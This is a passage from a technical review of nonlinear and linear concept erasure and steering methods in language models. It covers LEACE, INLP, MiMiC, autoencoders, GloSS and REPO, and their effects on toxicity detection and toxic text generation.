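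Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a conditional autoencoder. An encoder compresses the state x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the dependence between z and c. Because the decoder receives c separately, z can leave out the concept but must carry everything else. The researchers prove that if rebuilding is perfect and z is independent of c, then z keeps all the information in x apart from the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the content, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the ideal solution.

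Results on the biographies show how much the cost varies:

| Edit to BERT's hidden states | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE and density matching, 250 dimensions kept | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE and density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
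| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last three from Simai and colleagues, whose probes had five hidden layers. Larger probes tend to find more leakage, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the last three. Even so, LEACE preserves profession information almost perfectly but hides almost no gender information from a nonlinear probe, and bringing gender accuracy close to chance lowered profession accuracy by between 6 and 26 points.

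How much accuracy is lost also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues gave Obliviator the profession labels and applied it to states from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, accuracy at predicting gender fell to near chance, while profession accuracy fell only mildly. They take this as a sign that the trade-off reflects how a particular model mixes gender and profession information, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

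These experiments mostly edit a stored state and pass it to a classifier. Editing states while a model generates text is harder. When Simai and colleagues replaced each final hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B with the autoencoder's non-toxic version, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, so the output was unusable. Reconstructing the states without changing the concept did just as much damage, so the damage came from small reconstruction errors, not from removing toxicity. Nonlinear erasers therefore cannot simply replace LEACE in an experiment on behaviour.

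Erasure may also have a limit in principle. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other content, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a state could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to identify what to delete. Nobody has reason to think that language models encrypt toxicity, but a concept can be present in a form that one family of probes can't read, so low accuracy for that family is weak evidence that another will also fail.

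### How later layers rebuild a concept

Removing every trace of toxicity from one hidden state might not keep it out of later layers. If an experimenter edits only the last token of a comment, attention heads in the next layer can copy information from an unedited word such as "idiot" back into that position. Simai and colleagues edited the final layer because, they write, later attention over unmodified positions partly undoes an edit to an earlier block.

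Even when every token is edited, later layers can still work a concept out from other features. To test this, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove part of speech from one layer of BERT, let the model continue, and trained new probes on each of the following layers. When the word in question was visible in the input, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered later probe accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Removing it from a layer in the second half lowered later accuracy by 17 to 46 points. Early edits left more layers in which the model could recover the information, and the identity of the word probably survived them. A model that still represents the word "and" can easily work out that it is a conjunction.

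The result was very different when the researchers masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context. After they removed part of speech from the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. Recovery therefore depends on whether the model has another source for the same information. For toxicity it usually does, since the offending words are still in the text.

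Concept scrubbing is a partial remedy. It edits every layer in turn, removing any linear trace of the concept that the previous layer rebuilt. But *LEACE* applied each edit to a layer's input, so a layer can still rebuild a nonlinearly encoded concept and use it before the next edit. The last layer's output goes to the prediction step unedited.

Scrubbing at least fits a new direction at each layer, which matters for toxicity. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained toxicity probes at many layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that their directions rotated substantially through the network, becoming more consistent only near the output. Deleting a single middle-layer direction at every layer will therefore probably miss much of the concept elsewhere in the network.

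### Toxicity and topic

Toxicity is correlated with topic, because people are ruder about some subjects than others. It therefore falls short of the ideal case, in which a concept is unrelated to the rest of the content. Simai and colleagues measured the overlap on RealToxicityPrompts. They kept prompts with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 or at most 0.25 and balanced the two groups, so that guessing would be right half the time. They then sorted the prompts into 20 topics by clustering numerical summaries of the sentences. The topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for probes on the model's hidden states.

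So more than half of the probes' advantage over guessing is available from the topic alone. An edit that brought toxicity down to 50% would have to blur the topics until they no longer predicted it, and a model edited that way might write less abuse because it had partly lost track of the subject. Better models don't help here, since the correlation is in the prompts. (The 71.4% may overstate the problem a little. Clustering by sentence meaning could put the most obscene prompts together, in which case some of the "topics" are partly toxicity under another name.)

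Simai and colleagues also ran a simulation to test what other information the erasure damages. They made artificial states from three hidden factors and varied how strongly the concept was tied to the first. The autoencoder reduced recovery of the concept to chance at every strength. The two unrelated factors stayed almost perfectly recoverable. The first factor degraded gradually as its tie to the concept grew stronger, but most of it survived up to moderate strengths.

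The choice of labelled texts can create extra overlap between concepts. Akbari and colleagues built sets of tweets in which, for example, 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Obliviator removed more sentiment information along with dialect when the sets were more lopsided. A toxicity eraser fitted on abusive political comments and harmless cookery comments would have the same problem, so it would be better to balance the two classes by subject first.

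Labels also determine which part of toxicity an eraser removes. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) builds its toxicity subspace from individual tokens. A classifier scores a passage, then scores it again with one token masked or removed, and the token counts as toxic if the score drops enough. This works well for obscenities. But in "I know where your children go to school", no single word makes the sentence a threat, so the procedure would probably keep few tokens or none, and the resulting subspace would represent swearing more than threats. An eraser built on it could score perfectly when tested on these labels and still leave the model's representation of threats intact.

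One experiment in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) used a deliberately incomplete list of toxic words to choose attention heads in the model Mistral. It then scored the generated text for meaning, using a classifier, and for vocabulary. If the vocabulary improves much more than the meaning does, the edit has mostly suppressed bad words.

### Removing too much

Erasing other things along with the concept can mislead experiments on behaviour just as badly as failing to erase it, because a damaged model can look like one that needed the concept. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested all three erasure methods on BERT with both controls from the original amnesic probing work, random removal and supplying the true labels. The table shows word prediction accuracy, which was 94% before any edit.

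| Property removed | Method | Directions | After erasure | After random removal | With true labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 9% | 5% | 87% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 15% | 5% | 92% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65% | 94% | 97% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71% | 94% | 97% |
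| Broad part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90% | 94% | 97% |

INLP failed the random control for detailed part of speech as well as for grammatical relations. In both cases it deleted nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. Elazar and colleagues had drawn a firmer conclusion about detailed part of speech. In their run, INLP removed 585 directions and left 12% accuracy, compared with 56% for random removal. In the repetition, INLP removed 765 directions, and random removal left lower accuracy than INLP. A conclusion that depends on how many rounds INLP needs isn't very secure. Mean projection and LEACE passed the random control for all three properties.

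Elazar and colleagues found that supplying labels to an unedited BERT and retraining it adds 3 or 4 points to the original 94%, so full recovery in the last column means about 97 or 98%. Mean projection and LEACE reach that level every time, while INLP falls about ten points short for grammatical relations. Even full recovery doesn't prove that an edit removed only the concept. As Elazar and colleagues point out, the edit may also have removed unrelated information that the model can do without once it has the labels.

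Another check is whether the edited model makes the mistakes that losing the concept should cause. After Elazar and colleagues removed broad part-of-speech information from BERT, its accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. It also began to predict content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern. A comparable check for toxicity would be whether the edited model confuses insults with compliments but still gets spelling and arithmetic right.

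Removing random directions as a control matches the number of directions deleted in the real edit, but not necessarily the size of the change to the states. A random direction in a high-dimensional space usually accounts for little of the variation in the states, while the direction between two class averages may account for a lot. The real edit can therefore move the states much further than the control. A fairer control would also match the average size of the change.

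Random damage does not always reduce toxicity. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) subtracted a toxic direction at selected attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model. With a mild form of the edit, toxicity fell when the heads were chosen by any trained method and rose when they were chosen at random. Each evaluation was run only once, so differences of a few points could be noise. Editing random heads in the Mistral experiment also left toxicity the same or raised it. These results make it harder to attribute a fall in toxicity after a targeted edit to general damage, provided that the text is still fluent. To check fluency, the 8-billion-parameter study tracked perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

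### Why probes must be new

Testing an edit with the probe that helped to design it is close to useless, because the edit may defeat only that probe. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) gives an example. A conceptor is a soft filter based on how a model's states vary when the model displays some trait, and the conceptor's complement shrinks the directions in which those states vary most. The complement is invertible, so in principle it removes no information. If it shrinks a direction to 90% of its length, a new linear probe can get exactly the same score by enlarging the corresponding weight.

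The researchers confirmed this on seven traits, including "evil", "impolite" and "sycophancy", in three chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they had 200 averaged hidden states from answers to instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They fitted each edit on 120 states, trained a new linear probe on another 40 and tested the probe on the remaining 40. The figures below are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5.

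| Edit | Balanced accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.893 |
| Conceptor complement | 0.893 |
| LEACE | 0.663 |
| One random direction | 0.893 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 |
| 20 random directions | 0.891 |

LEACE did about as well with one direction as INLP did with 20, and the random controls had almost no effect. LEACE guarantees linear guardedness, but 0.663 is still well above chance. This is probably because of the sampling error that Jin and colleagues measured, since 120 examples give only a rough estimate of the averages in a space of 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. The edits therefore left a linear trace of the concepts, and possibly a nonlinear one too. Razdan and Balamurugan say that the drop doesn't show an absence of the underlying information. They generated no text after applying LEACE or INLP, so the study doesn't show whether the models became any less evil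 or impolite.

They did generate text with the conceptor, and the experiment's design would suit erasure too. Their full edit measured each state's distance from the average for the trait, applied the filter, and doubled the result. The filter was so weak at this setting that the full edit enlarged every direction by a factor of at least 1.66. To find out what the filter contributed, they compared the full edit with the same edit without it. Across four of the traits, 285 of 480 pairs of answers differed in wording, but the strength of the trait did not differ consistently. If they had compared the full edit only with an unedited model, they might have credited the filter with changes that came from the other parts.

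Simai and colleagues apply the idea of invertibility to toxicity. MiMiC, a steering method from Singh and colleagues, gives toxic states the same average and covariance as non-toxic ones. New probes identified toxicity in the steered states with only 71.3% accuracy, close to what the topic alone would allow. But when the researchers reversed the edit mathematically and trained new probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, so the steered states still contained the information in a form the earlier probes couldn't use. Probes reached 77.1% on states edited by Simai and colleagues' own autoencoder. That is worse than MiMiC's result before reversal, but the autoencoder compresses the state into a smaller code and has no inverse.

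### When erasure changes nothing

Suppose researchers linearly erase toxicity from a chat model and it still refuses abusive requests exactly as before. If new linear probes confirm the erasure, the refusals evidently don't need the linear signal at the layer where it was removed. This is evidence against the simple picture in which refusal depends directly on one toxicity direction. But it doesn't show that the model can refuse abuse without detecting it, because after LEACE the model might still detect abuse nearly as well as before by nonlinear means, just as gender remained 98.6% readable in the biographies.

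The effect of erasure can depend on the layer. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not harm word prediction. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, accuracy fell after edits to some middle layers, though not by much for the beginnings of phrases. BERT may already have used the information by the last layer.

Such an experiment would benefit most from new nonlinear probes at the edited layer and every later one. If they still detect toxicity easily, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence about whether the model must recognise toxicity to avoid it. If their accuracy falls to about the level that topic alone allows, and the model still refuses, the case that avoidance is independent of recognition becomes much stronger. It also helps to show that the same method, applied at the same layer to something the model plainly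 needs, changes its behaviour. Otherwise, the edit may have been too weak to have an effect.

A small sample can also produce a null result. In one of Razdan and Balamurugan's comparisons, the filter seemed to lower sycophancy by 4.75 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from a 13-point fall to a 2-point rise. That interval includes zero, but also a reduction large enough for most people to care about.

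A change in behaviour is easier to interpret, because it is informative even when erasure is incomplete. If removing part of the toxicity signal makes a model more abusive, and random edits of the same size do not, then the model was using some of the information that the edit removed. That information could be toxicity itself or a correlated feature such as topic or profanity.

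## Should a model that cannot tell toxic from harmless text write more toxic text, or less?

Singh and colleagues warn that erasure might make a model write more toxic text, based on a contrast with gender. A model that can't tell text about men from text about women can't treat the two differently, which is usually the goal of erasing gender. With toxicity, the goal is for the model to treat the two kinds of text differently and write only the harmless kind. They did not test this possibility.

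Erasing the distinction between toxic and harmless text does not make a model favor harmless text. Whether it makes toxic text more frequent depends on how the model was using the distinction. If the model used it to avoid writing abuse, erasure would remove that restraint. A base model that used it to continue abusive text in the same style would instead lose its cue to be abusive.

### The midpoint between toxic and harmless

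Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) made a related objection in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*. A state halfway between "he was a doctor" and "she was a doctor" is neutral about gender, but a state halfway between an insult and a harmless sentence is what they call "half-toxic".

LEACE gives both classes the same average state. Because it leaves the overall average unchanged, this shared state is the average over all the texts used to fit it. If half of those texts are toxic, it is the midpoint between the original class averages. If only one in ten is toxic, it lies nine tenths of the way from the toxic average to the harmless one. Balancing such a dataset makes probe accuracy easier to interpret, but it also moves the shared average toward the toxic side.

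Mean projection moves both averages to zero along the chosen direction, but zero may not lie between the original averages. If toxic states average 5 and harmless states average 3, zero lies beyond the harmless average, so the shift alone could lower toxicity. If toxic states average −3 and harmless states average −5, zero lies beyond the toxic average, so the shift alone could raise toxicity.

Wang and colleagues designed their projection to avoid the midpoint. They masked the most toxic words in a sentence one at a time until a classifier gave it less than a 25% chance of being toxic. They then subtracted BERT's representation of the masked sentence from that of the original, and looked for the main directions among many such differences. They kept directions along which a toxic sentence's component roughly equalled the difference between its component and that of its masked version. The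 masked version's component is then near zero, so removing the toxic sentence's component moves it to about the harmless value. They tested the result with classifiers and generated no text, because generation would have made it harder to tell what had caused any detoxification.

### Mean matching and MiMiC

Linear guardedness requires only that the two classes have equal averages, and an edit can achieve that by moving only the toxic states. Singh and colleagues derived the affine edit that does this with the smallest average squared change. This edit, which they call mean matching, adds μₕ − μₜ to every toxic state and leaves harmless states unchanged, where μₜ is the toxic average and μₕ is the harmless average.

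The toxic states must move by μₕ − μₜ on average. Any variation in how they move adds to the squared change, so moving every toxic state by exactly μₕ − μₜ keeps that change smallest. Researchers were already steering models by adding a fixed vector to their hidden states, and this result gave the practice a justification.

Mean matching and LEACE can both satisfy linear guardedness, so a linear probe's failure does not show which way an edit moved the states. On balanced data, LEACE moves the average toxic state toward the harmless side, but only half as far as mean matching does. It also moves the average harmless state the same distance toward the toxic side.

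Mean matching leaves the spread of the toxic states unchanged. MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals", also gives them the covariance of the harmless states. It replaces a toxic state x with W(x − μₜ) + μₕ, where

W = Σₜ^(−1/2) (Σₜ^(1/2) Σₕ Σₜ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₜ^(−1/2)

and Σₜ and Σₕ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. With one number per state, W is just the harmless standard deviation divided by the toxic one. Suppose toxic states average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless states average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Mean matching moves a toxic state at 7 to 5. MiMiC halves its distance from the average and moves it to 4.

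If both classes follow bell curves, MiMiC makes their distributions identical, and no probe can separate them. Real hidden states don't fit bell curves exactly, and probes still detect some toxicity after MiMiC. Nonlinear probes detect even more after mean matching. Simai and colleagues found that new probes could identify the originally toxic states with 99.2% accuracy after mean matching, compared with 86.8% before any edit. Accuracy probably rose because the edit moves only the toxic states, which leaves a trace that probes can detect.

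Steering of this kind also needs a way to decide which states are toxic. While GPT-2 large was generating text, Singh and colleagues edited its last hidden state whenever that state was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. This rule and a trained classifier both made the text less toxic, but the rule worked better. The system as a whole could still recognize toxicity, because the rule operated outside the model.

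### An invented example

A small made-up model shows why the effect of erasure could go either way. Suppose the log-odds of writing an insult (the logarithm of the probability of writing one divided by the probability of not writing one) are

−3 + (a − b)z

The variable z is the model's internal representation of the prompt's toxicity, 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The number a measures how strongly the model imitates a toxic prompt, and b measures how strongly it avoids responding with toxic text of its own. Erasure on balanced data sets z to 0.5 for every prompt, and steering changes z from 1 to 0 for toxic prompts. The table gives the probability of an insult.

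| Prompt and edit | Imitation only (a = 2, b = 0) | Stronger avoidance (a = 2, b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, no edit | 27% | 0.7% |
| Toxic, after erasure | 12% | 1.8% |
| Toxic, after steering | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Harmless, no edit | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Harmless, after erasure | 12% | 1.8% |

After toxic prompts, erasure makes the imitating model less than half as likely to write an insult and the avoiding model more than twice as likely. Singh and colleagues' warning therefore holds for toxic prompts when avoidance is stronger than imitation. The insult rates also depend on the value at which erasure fixes z. If one in ten of the texts used to fit the erasure were toxic, that value would be 0.1, and the imitating model would write insults 5.7% of the time and the avoiding model 3.9%.

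The rate of insults on harmless prompts changes in the opposite direction from the rate on toxic prompts, so the result can depend on the choice of prompts. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, the average rate of insults falls in both models, from 15.8% to 11.9% in the imitating model and from 2.7% to 1.8% in the avoiding model. These averages alone don't show the avoiding model's rise on toxic prompts.

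Steering can also increase toxicity. In the avoiding model, it raises the rate after toxic prompts from 0.7% to 4.7%, because the prompt's toxicity no longer triggers avoidance. An increase is less likely when the edit comes just before the output, as in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because a direction there may relate more to the next word than to the prompt. *LinEAS* (2025) reports that two steering methods slightly increased toxicity in two models when applied at certain layers. That result fits the example, but noise or a badly estimated direction could also explain it.

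The example assumes that imitation and avoidance use the same representation of the prompt. If a real model uses a separate direction for each, an edit could remove one and leave the other. A model might also avoid insults by detecting them in what it is about to write, regardless of the prompt.

### Models that have seen more toxic text

Researchers can vary how well a model recognizes toxic text by changing the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

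In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this to models that are then detoxified in some way. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed while raising the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each step.

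The models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan in their training data rose. Li and colleagues also trained a probe on each attention head of the models with 0% and 25% 4chan data. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the 25% model (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which are the most useful for steering.

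Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity becomes less entangled with other features when a model trains on more of it. They define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. High entanglement makes editing harder, because moving a state along one direction also changes its component along another. They measured entanglement in toy models that represented 12 features in four dimensions. Features rare in the training data were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them reduced their entanglement to nearly that of the other features. The evidence for Olmo-1B is indirect and consists mainly of the higher probe accuracy.

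They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below are Perspective API ratings, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and benign statements about minority groups.

| Detoxification | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
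| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without detoxification, the model that was better at recognizing toxicity also wrote more toxic text, so recognizing toxicity isn't enough to make a model avoid it. With any of the four detoxification methods, it wrote less toxic text than the clean model. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that, toxicity with steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

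This gives some support to the idea behind Singh and colleagues' warning, that recognition is worth keeping. The preference optimization result is the most relevant because the model itself had to learn to avoid toxic text, whereas in the steering experiment the researchers found the toxic direction and steered the model away from it. But a model trained on 4chan differs from one that wasn't in many ways besides recognition, and in particular it has learned to write like 4chan. A model trained on little abusive text is therefore a poor stand-in for one that learned about abuse and then had the concept erased.

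### What preference training leaves in place

Lee and colleagues argued that preference training lowers toxicity by teaching the model to bypass the weights that promote toxic words. Their explanation was influential, but later work found it incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) measured the contribution of "toxic neurons", the units whose outputs point toward toxic words. The experiment took models that had not yet undergone direct preference optimization (DPO) and set only these neurons to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must involve other parts of the network.

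*MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding one fixed direction to the model's hidden states. The underlying formula is exact only at the token where the preferred and rejected replies first differ, and the direction can vary with that pair of tokens. To the extent the approximation holds, DPO resembles steering much more than erasure, because adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the difference between toxic and harmless states. A new probe would therefore detect toxicity just as well.

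Other evidence suggests that recognition survives this kind of training. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), instruction-trained models were consistently better than their base versions at judging whether a sentence was toxic. Developers can also use a model's ability to recognize toxic text to train it to avoid writing such text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* used probes on the model's hidden states to choose the preferred reply in each training pair, as a proof of concept that such training can reduce toxicity.

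A trained model that both recognizes and avoids toxic text may use recognition to avoid it, or the two abilities may have improved separately. Distinguishing these possibilities requires intervening on recognition.

### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have measured the toxicity of a model's writing after LEACE or INLP erased the toxicity label. Singh and colleagues tested LEACE on predicting professions from biographies, but left it out of their toxicity experiment. Simai and colleagues' text-generation tests compare several kinds of steering, but not LEACE or INLP. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used LEACE to erase information about whether a prompt was political. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) projects a toxic subspace out of a model's weights. This edit is related, but it doesn't guarantee that linear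 probes will fail on the hidden states.

The closest substitute is REPO, a training method from *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026). It uses pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. A small classifier was trained to predict from each token's final hidden state whether the continuation was toxic or harmless, and the language model was trained to make the classifier fail. A second part of the training kept the model's predictions on the harmless continuations close to those of the original model. This limited how far the harmless states could move, so the toxic states had to move toward them.

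The average toxicity of GPT-2 small on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.51 to 0.19, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed. With a linear discriminator, which makes the method more like linear erasure, toxicity fell to 0.24. Training on the harmless continuations alone reduced it only to 0.45, so most of the improvement seems to have come from making toxic and harmless text hard to tell apart.

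So a model can write less toxic text when its final hidden states no longer separate toxic from harmless continuations. But here both classes ended up on the harmless side, whereas LEACE on balanced data would put them in the middle. The models were also base models, which probably imitate toxic prompts more than they avoid them. Singh and colleagues' warning is most plausible when erasure puts both classes in the middle and the model tends to avoid toxic prompts rather than imitate them.

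REPO also left the model with some ability to recognize toxic text. Its edits changed the hidden states mostly in later layers and mostly at toxic words, so the model must still have been detecting those words somewhere in its earlier layers.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tried to undo detoxification with a projection. At each layer, they took the difference between the average hidden states of the original and detoxified models on toxic text, and removed that direction while the detoxified model was running. The projection raised the toxicity of GPT-2 medium from 0.21 to 0.31 when the model had been detoxified with REPO, and from 0.22 to about 0.32 when it had been detoxified with DPO. Its toxicity before detoxification was 0.51. In Gemma 2B, the same projection had almost no effect. The GPT-2 result shows that removing a direction can make a model more toxic when the direction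 carries what the model learned about avoiding toxic text. But this direction came from comparing two models, and a direction fitted to toxic and harmless labels could be quite different.

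## What happens to toxic output when toxic directions are projected out?

Toxicity scores fell in most experiments that projected "toxic directions" out of a language model. But in the experiments that generated text, researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to write obscene words, not for the difference between toxic and harmless prompts, which LEACE or mean projection would remove. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves when it can no longer distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones.

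### A classifier that stops answering "toxic"

The earliest experiment, by Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), generated no text. The researchers selected seven of the 32 main directions that separated BERT's representations of toxic sentences from those of masked versions of the same sentences. They trained a linear classifier on unedited representations, then projected out the seven directions and counted how many sentences the classifier still labeled toxic. Each test below used 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless sentences from a dataset other than the one that supplied the directions.

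| Directions from | Tested on | Toxic sentences labeled toxic | Harmless sentences labeled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Wikipedia comments | 867 → 1 | 134 → 0 |
| Civil Comments | RealToxicityPrompts | 890 → about 29 | 216 → 3 |
| Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | 834 → 3 | 300 → 0 |
| Wikipedia comments | RealToxicityPrompts | 890 → 37 | 216 → 4 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Civil Comments | 834 → 42 | 300 → 13 |
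| RealToxicityPrompts | Wikipedia comments | 867 → 170 | 134 → 23 |

Projecting out directions from Civil Comments or Wikipedia reduced the number of toxic sentences the classifier detected to less than 5% of the original number. The weakest result was a reduction to 20%, for directions from RealToxicityPrompts tested on Wikipedia comments. The edited representations stayed fairly close to the originals, with average cosine similarities between 0.68 and 0.81.

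The classifier's accuracy fell to between 50 and 57%, close to guessing, because it labeled almost everything harmless. Shifting every representation by the same amount toward the harmless side would have had the same effect, without making toxic and harmless sentences any more alike. Removing single directions also skewed the labels toward one class. With no edit, the classifier labeled 1,001 of the 2,000 Wikipedia sentences toxic. Removing only the strongest direction lowered that number to 217, and removing only the fifth strongest raised it to 1,978.

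In the last row of the table, the classifier still labeled toxic sentences as toxic about seven times as often as it did harmless ones, so the edited representations still contained some information about toxicity. Wang and colleagues did not report results from a new classifier trained on the edited representations, which could have measured how much remained.

### Projecting obscene words out of the weights

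Most later researchers who edited text-generating models worked on the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that adds a weighted sum of vectors to the hidden state. The vectors are fixed model weights, and their coefficients depend on the text. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector promotes. Some vectors mainly promote obscenities. These are the toxic weights that Lee and colleagues found almost unchanged after preference training.

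In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) silenced the 500 vectors that best matched a toxicity probe. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The drop was small partly because a vector's coefficient can be negative. For example, one vector in GPT-2 medium promotes words such as "stabilized" and "helps" when its coefficient is positive, and obscenities when it is negative. Other vectors can therefore combine to promote obscene words even after the 500 are silenced.

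A projection avoids this problem. If every vector loses its component along some direction, no weighted sum of the vectors can point along that direction, whatever the coefficients. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, built a method on this idea, and their 2026 paper tests it on newer models. GloSS (global toxic subspace suppression) has four steps:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model. At each layer, record how the feed-forward outputs differ within each pair, and find the main directions among the differences.
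2. List the tokens that each direction promotes most, and score the direction by how many of them are on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the directions that score well above average, from whichever layer, and condense them into a small set shared by all layers.
4. Project this set out of the feed-forward weights, from a chosen layer to the last.

The shared set had four directions in GPT-2 medium, out of 1,024 dimensions, and 45 in Mistral 7B, out of 4,096.

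The researchers tested the edited models on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to draw out toxic text. They scored the first ten tokens of each continuation with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment datasets. The perplexities below are for Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after GloSS | Perplexity before | Perplexity after GloSS |
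|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 | 0.208 | 29.70 | 32.31 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.283 | 13.24 | 14.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 | 0.352 | 14.67 | 14.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 | 0.271 | 7.49 | 7.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 17.37 |

Toxicity fell by between 24% (OPT) and 57% (GPT-2 medium), and perplexity rose by at most 15%. The researchers also tested the last four models on about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection with longer prompts. Toxicity fell more on these prompts. In Qwen3 8B, for example, it fell from 0.614 to 0.134.

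General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in toxicity. Removing the same number of random directions from the last four models raised perplexity more than GloSS did, to 13.83 in Qwen3 8B, but left toxicity within 0.014 of its original value on the RealToxicityPrompts set.

The effect depends heavily on which layers are edited. In Mistral 7B, projecting from layer 2 onward raised perplexity to 231.7, so the text was probably nonsense, while starting at layer 3 kept it at 9.7. Most of the edits in the table don't change the early layers.

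GloSS targets vocabulary more than meaning, because it uses a list of bad words to choose which directions to remove. In Qwen3 8B, skipping this selection step raised toxicity after the edit from 0.253 to 0.298 and perplexity from 11.38 to 15.24. Duan and colleagues note that a toxicity classifier could replace the list. That might help with threats and polite cruelty, which contain no listed words.

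Some of the removed directions also promote non-toxic words. One of the top two directions in GPT-J promotes "males", "females" and words about sex, and one in OPT promotes "male", "female" and words about sexual violence. An edited model might therefore write less well about medicine, sex discrimination or rape trials. This would barely affect average perplexity on Wikipedia, since few articles cover these subjects.

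Duan and colleagues argue that all layers share the same toxic subspace. In GPT-2 medium, the five directions that best matched the bad-word list came from layers 14 to 21 and were almost parallel. But some similarity was likely, because the researchers had selected all five for promoting the same words through the same output matrix. When they added 100 times the layer-14 direction to the average state at the first and last layers, the top tokens became obscenities. An addition that large would probably dominate the state at any layer, whether or not that layer normally uses the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, probes for detecting toxicity rotate substantially between layers. A model could use the same directions across layers to produce obscene words but different ones to recognize them.

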